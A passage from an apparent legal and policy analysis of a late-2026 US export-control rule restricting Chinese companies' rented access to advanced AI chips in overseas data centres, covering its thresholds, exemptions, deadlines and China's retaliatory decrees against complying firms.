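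That distinction works poorly for AI training, because a customer who rents a cluster keeps the trained model and can run it on other machines for years, and so gets much of the benefit of owning the cluster. It does suit an engineering firm that rents a design program for an afternoon, because the firm cannot use the program once the rental ends.

Some limits already applied, such as those in BIS's May 2025 warning about models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but they did not cover ordinary commercial rentals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, which predates the November rule, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not get the chips.

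### What § 744.24 requires

Under the new § 744.24, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the headquarters test. It uses the same wording as that test but applies it to the buyer's customers instead of the buyer.

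The control also covers indirect access. If a Malaysian data centre leases machines to a cloud reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a Beijing company, the data centre is still supplying the Beijing company. Because the data centre's only contract is with the reseller, it has to ask the reseller about the reseller's customers.

The control covers 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips, computers that contain them, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. Chips too weak for either category are still not covered, no matter how many a data centre rents to China.

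As Morrison Foerster describes it, the requirement depends on the data centre, not on which machines the Chinese customer uses. If an operator in Frankfurt with 50,000 H200s rented 1,000 of them to a Beijing company, its supplier would apparently need a licence for the next delivery, even if all the new chips were for a German carmaker. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Some operators may decide that serving one mid-sized Chinese customer is not worth the trouble.

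Spreading a customer's work across several buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H200s each, both serving the same Beijing company, have about 7.9 million TPP apiece and 15.8 million together. They exceed the threshold if the operator runs them as one system, but not if they are really separate.

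The duty continues after delivery. An operator might buy chips to serve Malaysian banks, lose the banks as customers two years later and offer the capacity to a Chinese internet company. BIS treats that change of use as an in-country transfer and requires the operator to get a licence for it. The same applies if the operator bought the machines second-hand and had no part in the original export.

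Nor can an operator rely on the de minimis rule, even if the American chips are a small part of a foreign-made machine.

#### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance runs social media services, so the exclusion could cover a good deal of what the largest Chinese customers do.

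The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police. The same H200s can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not be able to tell which they are doing. It is also unclear how to count chips when a customer does both. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 H200s and uses 1,500 for recommendations and 500 for training, counting only the 500 gives about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, while counting all of them gives nearly 32 million. BIS wrote that the requirement "will not apply" to recommender systems, which favours counting only the 500, but a careful operator would want that confirmed.

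#### A gentler review than for a purchase

BIS reviews rental applications under § 744.24 case by case, whereas a Chinese company's subsidiary that wants to buy H200s for Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. One reason to treat renting more leniently is that an independent operator keeps possession of the chips and can cut the customer off.

The contrast is sharper for Blackwell chips. The January 2026 policy of case-by-case review for China excludes the B200, which is well above the policy's performance ceiling. BIS mentioned no ceiling when it announced case-by-case review for § 744.24. An operator in Germany could therefore apply to rent a Beijing company computing on a cluster of B200s, and the application would face no formal presumption of denial, although the Beijing company could not expect to buy the chips itself. BIS may still refuse most of these applications, and it has published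 no decisions yet.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number that an operator can rent to restricted customers before it needs a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | About 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 | About 42 eight-chip servers |
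| GB300 | About 40,000 at its 16-bit rating | 301 | Just over four racks of 72 |

If a GB300 has a higher TPP in another number format, fewer GB300s would reach the threshold. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, 95 H200 servers would cost about $23 million. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex sought 44,820 petaflops of capacity in a single supplement to its agreement with Megaspeed, which is about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold.

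A cluster at the threshold is small compared with those used for the most advanced training. It can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running continuously at that speed, it would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold is also less than half of what that rule would have let a small buyer in Kenya purchase each year.

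The figure is low because BIS's stated aim is to prevent access to computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The diffusion rule would have let vetted data centres run models for Chinese customers. The November rule restricts that use abroad, although BIS still has no equivalent limit on computers in the United States.

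TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits the computing power available at one time, not the amount a customer uses over a year. A Beijing company could run 700 H200s continuously for three years without putting its supplier over the limit, but using 800 for a week would appear to cross it.

It is also not entirely clear whether the allowance of 12 million applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so an operator might argue for separate allowances. But the word "aggregate" suggests a combined total, as does Morrison Foerster's advice about separating groups of customers. A combined total also makes more sense, because otherwise a data centre could serve 50 Chinese companies with 700 H200s each without a licence.

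But a customer can still divide its business among operators. Ten unrelated data centres could each rent it 700 H200s, for a total of 7,000 chips and about 111 million TPP. Each site stays below the limit as long as the sites are not linked and none has other restricted customers. The customer would struggle to train one large model this way, because training needs fast connections between chips, but it could easily run many copies of a finished model. BIS could close the gap by counting each customer's rentals across all suppliers, but no supplier knows what the others are providing.

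### Services that began before the rule

Data centres that already provided more than the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster places this deadline in § 744.24(b)(3). The text requires operators to "obtain" a licence, so a pending application may not be enough.

An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS may cut off the operator's supply of new chips, which is unusual because a company that breaks the EAR normally risks a penalty for what it has done. BIS may have chosen this threat because the chips arrived before the control existed and the service itself is not an export.

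Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". The operators' best argument is that the EAR require licences for exports, reexports and transfers, and that an operator that has had the same machines, building and Beijing customer since 2025 has made none of these since the rule took effect. Operators can also point to two opinions in which BIS told companies that such services were outside the regulations.

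BIS can answer that those opinions were about the service, not the chips, and that nobody has a right to future deliveries on the old terms. That is persuasive for new chips, but it does not explain why an operator that wants no more chips needs a licence to keep serving an old customer. Such an operator also has little reason to fear losing future supplies.

Chinese-owned operators may also need a licence for chips that the May 2026 concession let them keep using. The concession covers "bona fide" operators, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) takes it to include data centres that may have received their chips without a valid licence. If a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia has 1,000 H200s and lets its parent use them, it appears to be supplying more than the threshold to a restricted company. The concession would let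 it continue, but it seems to need a licence by the November deadline. Applying is safer, though the application would give BIS the details of a purchase that may itself have been unlawful.

The 90 days apply to existing computing services. Chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly reported that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

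### Five more countries

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies no matter who will use the computing power, so a Thai hospital that orders a single H200 server for its own scans needs a licence.

The evidence for BIS's concern about diversion is clearest for South-East Asia. Megaspeed had dealings in all four South-East Asian countries, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore had investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. BIS's summary of the rule includes nothing comparable about Brazil.

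If BIS reviews these applications as it reviewed those for Vietnam under the 2023 rule, it will presume approval for buyers with no Chinese parent. The Thai hospital would then face paperwork and delay but little risk of refusal. The government would also learn about each sale before it happened, which is useful if the danger is that buyers conceal who they are.

#### A headquarters test that helps the buyer

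The five-country requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The seller has to report such sales, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Until now, what an exporter learned about a buyer's parent could only make a sale harder, but here a US-headquartered parent removes the need for a licence.

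An American cloud company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur can therefore buy 10,000 H200s without an individual licence, while a Malaysian-owned data centre needs one to buy even ten. A Japanese or German cloud company operating there also needs a licence, although its government is a US partner and it could buy the same chips at home without one. Requiring an American parent makes sense if the worry is diversion through shell companies, because US authorities can reach the parent directly. But a Japanese parent with a long public record is hardly more likely to be a front for Beijing, and BIS's summary does not explain why only American companies qualify. The exclusion gives American companies a commercial advantage over all other competitors in the region.

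The exclusion has two limits that a hasty reader might miss:

- It removes only the five-country requirement. An American operator in Malaysia that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies still needs a licence under § 744.24.
- A Beijing company's subsidiary in California might count as having its headquarters in the United States. It would still need a licence under the older headquarters test, because its ultimate parent is in Beijing.

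The exclusion also gives companies a reason to describe themselves as American. A group with a Cayman holding company, a chief executive in San Francisco and most of its managers in Singapore could avoid much of the burden by naming San Francisco as its headquarters. The monthly reports at least give BIS a record of which buyers made that choice.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule but kept some parts that its new controls depend on.

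| Provision | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for 3A090.a chips going to any country | Repealed |
| National quotas for the middle group of countries | Gone, along with the requirement they applied to |
| Control on the weights of closed AI models (4E091) | Repealed |
| Licence exceptions for the favoured countries and for small orders | Repealed |
| Licence exception for firms that develop, produce or store chips | Kept |
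| US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips worldwide | Kept |
| Licence requirement for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Restored in its earlier form |
| Licence requirement for buyers with a headquarters or parent in Macau or D:5 | Still in force |

The fourth row is partly a deduction. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed "a number of" exceptions and kept the one for manufacturers. The diffusion rule had created only three exceptions for chips. The status of validated end users is less clear. BIS described its 2025 changes as an update to an existing authorisation for data centres, so repealing the update should leave the older authorisation in place.

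The manufacturing exception has become more useful now that Malaysia and Singapore require licences. It lets a packaging plant in Malaysia keep handling H200s that will end up in Texas.

For most of the world, the repeal formalised what BIS had been doing since May 2025. A Swiss university needs no licence to buy H200s for its own research, and no national quota applies. But until November the regulations still required a licence, as GAO had pointed out. Companies no longer face a conflict between the regulations and a press release.

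The repeal matters more for model weights because it removed 4E091, their control list entry in the EAR. A customer that trains a closed model on rented chips can now take the weights to China without a licence under that entry. BIS presented chip and weight controls as complementary in January 2025, but the November 2026 rule relies on chip controls alone.

### Where the headquarters test is now

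Repealing the worldwide licence requirement removed the text that BIS had cited in May 2026 as the basis for restricting sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS plainly did not intend to lift that restriction. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS states that these subsidiaries need a licence "at present" and bases the new control on that requirement. But the preamble cites no paragraph of the EAR for the requirement.

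The numbering suggests that the headquarters test is still in § 742.6. BIS put the five-country requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1), so it has kept paragraph (A), where the May guidance located the test for 3A090.a chips, and divided it into parts. The test is most likely in another part of that paragraph. It could instead be in § 744.23, where BIS created the test in 2023 and left the version for 3A090.b chips. Moving it back there would be consistent with the restoration of the older destination requirements.

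The location matters when a buyer deceives a seller, because § 744.23 has a "knowledge" condition and the May version of paragraph (A) had none. If BIS kept the May wording, a server maker that properly checked a Frankfurt customer but missed its hidden parent in Shanghai would have a defence under § 744.23 but not under paragraph (A).

In January 2026 BIS kept the presumption of denial for restricted companies that want chips outside China and Macau. In its November summary, BIS announced case-by-case review only for § 744.24. A Chinese subsidiary that wants to buy its own H200s abroad should therefore still expect a refusal.

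### Objections to the rule, and a bill in Congress

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve "interim final" rules for emergencies, and that BIS cited its powers under a 2018 export control law. The government was partly responsible for the emergency, because BIS had known about rented computing since at least 2023, when it asked cloud companies how it might regulate the practice. But several months' notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, only four weeks before existing services need their licences. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of the comments.

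The rule's authorship is also unusual. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments. The rule is just as binding, but BIS officials now have to interpret and enforce a text that BIS says others wrote.

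American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, discussing earlier bills in Congress, argues that restricting remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well as hinder its adversaries. That concern applies less to the November rule, which does not restrict who may rent computers located in the United States. American cloud companies with data centres abroad could lose some Chinese business, though they can keep customers below the threshold and those that need only recommender systems.

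More awkwardly, the Beijing company in case C can rent from a data centre in Ohio, because the rule leaves out American data centres. BIS writes of data centres "wherever located", but its licence requirement is triggered only by an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and delivering Nvidia chips to a building in Ohio is none of these. The old view of cloud computing still applies to the rental, so the company can rent as much computing power as the operator will sell it, subject to other laws. US authorities can at least inspect the building and demand the operator's records.

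On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would let BIS go further by regulating foreigners' remote use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS would then have authority over the rental itself, including rentals in Ohio and those that began long ago. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the senators behind the Senate version. In mid-November ABC News still described the bill only as having passed the House.

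A company challenging the November rule could cite the bill and argue that Congress would not need a new law to regulate remote access if BIS already had that power in November. BIS could reply that § 744.24 controls shipments of chips according to their use, as BIS has done for years, including in its October 2022 control on supercomputer parts. That reply is good for new shipments and real changes of use. It is weakest for the February deadline, where there may be no shipment or change of use to control.

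John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes him as saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That fairly describes the policy on selling Blackwell chips but not H200s, which BIS has licensed for China in large numbers.

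Malaysia's prime minister objected to limits on non-American investors, the group the five-country requirement affects. Singapore said it was discussing the details with Washington. The day after the rule's release, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The three sales after 19 November

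| | Why the seller needs a licence | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: Beijing company, chips in China | Destination | Case by case, if the seller meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Case B: Singapore subsidiary of the Beijing company, chips in Malaysia | Ultimate parent in Beijing; destination | Presumption of denial |
| Case C: Singapore company with no Chinese parent, chips in Malaysia, Beijing customer | Beijing customer above the threshold; destination | Case by case under § 744.24 |

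The November rule made no practical difference to case A. The 1,000 H200s exceed the threshold in § 744.24, but the seller needed a licence to send them to China anyway.

In case B the seller now needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, as well as because the buyer's parent is Chinese. The Malaysia requirement would have settled the dispute about the headquarters test's supposed lapse, since the seller would have had to apply regardless of the parent. It would not apply to a shipment to Frankfurt, where the headquarters test still stops the Beijing company's subsidiary from buying chips freely.

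Case C changed the most, from a sale that needed no licence to one that needs a licence for two reasons. Small changes to the facts can remove either reason.

| Change to case C | Licence needed for Malaysia? | Licence needed under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The operator rents at most 757 of the H200s to restricted customers | Yes | No |
| The Beijing company uses the chips only for a recommender system | Yes | No |
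| The operator has an American parent | No, but the seller files monthly reports | Yes |
| The chips go to Germany instead | No | Yes |

If an operator in Germany rented 757 of the chips to the Beijing company and the other 243 to German firms, the seller would not need a licence. If the Singapore company had been renting all 1,000 chips to the Beijing company since before 19 November, it would have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS would have to decide whether to let the service continue, having twice declared that its regulations did not cover it.

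## China's countermeasures against companies that comply

A data-centre operator in Singapore that stops serving a Beijing company because of the November rule complies with US law, but a Chinese ministry or court may treat that decision as discrimination against a Chinese company, or as help in enforcing a foreign law that China rejects. A seller that turns away the subsidiary in case B has the same problem. It would struggle to claim another reason for refusing, because it would have treated a buyer with a Malaysian parent differently.

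On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American companies about six decrees that China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued since April (ABC News, *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China*, 2026). The decrees add to three older sets of rules.

### What the Chinese rules cover

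| Instrument | Conduct it covers | Who may act | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List rules (2020) | A foreign company breaks off normal dealings with a Chinese one, or discriminates against it, and causes serious harm | A group of ministries, with its office in the Commerce Ministry | Limits on trade, investment and entry; fines |
| Blocking rules (2021) | Obeying a foreign law that the Commerce Ministry has ordered people to ignore | Commerce Ministry; Chinese companies can sue | Warning, order to correct, fine; damages |
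| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Taking part in foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China | State Council departments | Asset freezes, visa bans and other restrictions |
| Decree 834 | Harming the security of China's supply chains | State Council departments | Limits on trade, investment, cooperation and entry |
| Decree 835 | Carrying out, or helping to carry out, "improper" foreign measures that reach outside the foreign state's territory | Justice Ministry and other departments; Chinese companies can sue | Asset seizures, bans on trade and data transfers, entry bans, fines; damages |
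| Decree 837 | Restricted transfers of capital, technology, data or technical staff out of China; foreign rules that discriminate against China | Chinese government | Countermeasures |
| Decree 839 | Moving supplies of critical minerals away from China | Chinese government | Similar to Decree 834 |
| Decree 841 | Being subject to Chinese counter-sanctions; for Chinese citizens, breaking export-control rules | Border officials | Refusal of visas or entry; exit bans |
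| Decree 842 | No misconduct needed; applies to protected foreign chip designs | Chinese companies can challenge the protection; the state can license a design in a national emergency | Loss of protection or control |

The last four descriptions come from the US warning, as reported in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) and *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (China Money Network, 2026). The US government has an interest in making the decrees sound severe.

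Decree 835, in force since 13 April 2026, deals most directly with companies that obey foreign law. The Justice Ministry leads in deciding whether a foreign measure is improper. According to the text in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), it is to consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China or Chinese companies.

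A company cannot be sure it is safe from the decree's ban on carrying out a measure just because the ministry has announced no finding. The law firm CMS, in *State Council Decree 835*, reads the ban as applying once the ministry has announced its finding. But the wording is looser, because the ministry "may" announce a finding and the ban is in a separate sentence.

China can put a foreign company that promotes or takes part in an improper measure on the Malicious Entity List. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) identifies nine kinds of penalty. These penalties can extend to companies that the listed company controls, set up or helps to run, which goes further than BIS's Entity List does while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The decree also applies to organisations outside China, according to *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026).

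The blocking rules may fit the Singapore operator better. They apply when a foreign law improperly restricts normal business between Chinese companies and those of third countries, which could describe an American law that restricts a Singapore supplier's business with a Beijing customer. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) argues that Decree 835 leaves such situations to the Commerce Ministry under the blocking rules. If the operator were American, the supplier would not be from a third country, and the Justice Ministry would probably take the lead.

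China's Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, telling people not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. The ministry has not used the order to block the chip controls, but it has shown that it will use its blocking power against American law.

China can apply its older rules on unreliable entities without finding that the foreign law is improper. Article 2 of the Commerce Ministry's *不可靠实体清单规定* (2020) covers a foreign company that breaks off normal transactions in violation of "normal market principles". An operator could argue that obeying the law that governs its chips is a normal commercial reason for ending a transaction, but the ministries would judge that argument themselves. In February 2025 the Commerce Ministry added an American clothing group and a gene-sequencing company to the unreliable entity list, according to Han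 Kun's *中国反制裁及出口管制相关清单措施概述* (2025).

Decree 834 may also cover companies that refuse to deal with Chinese counterparties because of foreign restrictions. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* warns that these companies could face scrutiny in China.

Of the other decrees, Decree 837 bears most directly on the headquarters test. The US warned that Beijing could penalise companies for decisions it considers discriminatory towards Chinese investment overseas, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks* (2026). Refusing to sell H200s to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore could be such a decision. Decree 842 gives China a way to pressure chip designers such as Nvidia even if they have not refused a sale.

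### Beijing's case and Washington's answer

If two law-abiding Singapore companies order the same chips for the same building in Malaysia, the one with a parent in Beijing faces a presumption of denial, while the one with an American parent needs no licence. China can fairly call this discrimination by corporate nationality, even though the test formally depends on where the headquarters is and also covers companies from 21 other embargoed countries. BIS looks at ownership because it wants to stop Chinese companies from training models on servers abroad, but China can still object that the test treats every Chinese company as a suspect, including a shop or a hospital group.

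Beijing also objects to the reach of the rules. At a briefing on 17 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "long-arm jurisdiction" and economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

China's own practice weakens the objection. Under Article 4 of Decree 835, China claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection with the country. In April 2026 the Commerce Ministry forbade foreigners to supply seven European organisations with Chinese-origin dual-use goods, a reexport control much like those in the EAR. The American rules are broader because they also cover goods that never came from the United States.

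Where both states claim jurisdiction, Article 4 suggests that they resolve the conflict through treaties or talks. This does little to help a company that has to decide what to do before the states reach an agreement. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association, warned in *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) that Japanese businesses risk being caught between the two systems.

The US government has responded that China is punishing companies for obeying US law. Its November warning stated that American companies "should not have to choose" between complying with that law and protecting their staff and investments from retaliation, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026). It advised them to review their exposure, strengthen compliance and take legal advice. This advice is sensible, but companies that follow it still face the same choice.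 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, went further than the warning and called it "dangerous to do business in China" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Trump Administration Issues Warning for Companies Doing Business in China* (2026).

The Chinese Commerce Ministry replied on 1 December that China's laws are defensive, target no particular country and give law-abiding companies nothing to worry about. It blamed American export controls and sanctions for the risks. According to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), the ministry also cited a US-China Business Council survey in which 92 per cent of American companies reported profitable operations in China. These companies therefore have profits to lose there. The ministry's assurance does little to help a company that can obey Chinese law only by breaking American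 law.

### What China has done since the November rule

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way, though EconoTimes noted that it did not specify how it would act. The ministry's statement, published in 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. That phrase is close to the legal test in the blocking rules, so a blocking order is one plausible countermeasure, but the ministry may have used the wording only out of habit.

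By early December, China had announced no countermeasure that it tied to the rule. On 30 November it announced export controls on legged robots, effective 29 December, but nothing in the reports connects them to chips. A proposal to control exports of China's own advanced chip designs dates from October, before the rule.

Diplomacy may explain the delay. Trump and Xi Jinping were both at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and Xi is due in Miami in mid-December for the G20 summit.

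China has moved quickly in other disputes. Two weeks after the Pentagon updated its list of alleged Chinese military companies in June 2026, China imposed trade and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, which Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes as a likely response to the update. In August it acted against seven more in response to measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures*. Both actions responded to US government measures, so they are weak evidence of how China would treat a company that merely obeyed the chip controls.

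China is not publicly known to have penalised a company for obeying the US controls. By late August, the Justice Ministry had used Decree 835 twice, both times against European Union foreign-subsidy investigations, which concerned the security-equipment company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. CMS found that China had not by then publicly put anyone on the Malicious Entity List or issued a prohibition order under the decree. This is weak reassurance for data-centre operators, because the US rule that exposes most of them to this risk is only weeks old, and because China might put pressure on a company without publishing a decision.

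### A Singapore operator's choices

Suppose the Singapore company in case C has a sales office in Shanghai and has rented all 1,000 of its H200s in Malaysia to the Beijing company since 2025. It has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence for the service.

| Choice | Exposure under US law | Exposure under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | None if BIS grants it in time; otherwise the operator has to stop or cut the service | Some, for giving US officials information about the customer |
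| End the contract | None under § 744.24 | Greatest: a lawsuit by the customer, or penalties for refusing to deal with it |
| Cut the customer to 757 chips | None under § 744.24, if it has no other restricted customers | The same kinds of claim, over a smaller loss |
| Carry on without a licence | Loss of future chip supplies, and perhaps penalties | None for refusing the customer |

Applying to BIS keeps the customer's service running while the agency decides, at least until the deadline. The customer benefits if the application succeeds, so it is unlikely to complain. But the operator has to ask who owns the customer and how it uses the chips, then pass the answers to BIS. Both Justice Ministry findings under Decree 835 concerned foreign authorities gathering information from Chinese companies. Decree 834 also restricts collecting supply-chain information in China, according to Squire Patton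 Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime*. The operator can reduce this risk by relying on public filings and on records it already holds in Singapore or Malaysia.

If China declared the American rule improper, the Beijing company might need an exemption from the Justice Ministry to help with the application. Decree 835 lets only Chinese citizens and organisations request an exemption, so the Singapore operator could not request one in its own name. CMS knows of no public example of how the ministry handles these requests.

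Under the blocking rules, a Chinese company has 30 days to report a foreign law that improperly restricts its business, so the operator's letter ending the contract could lead the customer to report the matter to the Commerce Ministry. The customer could sue for damages under those rules if the operator had complied with a law covered by a blocking order. It could already try to sue under Decree 835, but its case would be much stronger if the Justice Ministry had declared the American rule improper. A Chinese court could enforce a judgment against the Shanghai office's assets, and staff who travel there might face entry bans. The operator could also owe damages under the contract, depending on its terms.

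Cutting the service to 757 chips leaves the customer 243 short. If the customer can rent those from an unrelated operator, it has little loss to claim. A customer that needs the chips only for recommender systems could keep all 1,000 under an exemption, but the exemption requires reporting, so the operator would still give BIS information about a Chinese customer.

An operator that continues the service without a licence avoids a dispute with the customer but risks its chip supply. Buying more chips for the service without a licence would be an ordinary violation, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. For another 1,000 H200s worth $30 million, the fine could reach $60 million.

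The operator's best course is probably to apply for a BIS licence early and agree with the customer that it will cut the service to 757 chips if BIS has not granted the licence by the deadline. That keeps the operator within American law and gives the customer little reason to complain in China.

Beijing would have few ways to punish a company that complied with US controls if the company had no office, staff or assets in China, although it could still bar Chinese companies from doing business with it. Such a ban would seriously harm an operator that earns most of its money from Chinese customers, because the operator needs China's permission to keep those customers as well as US permission to get its chips.
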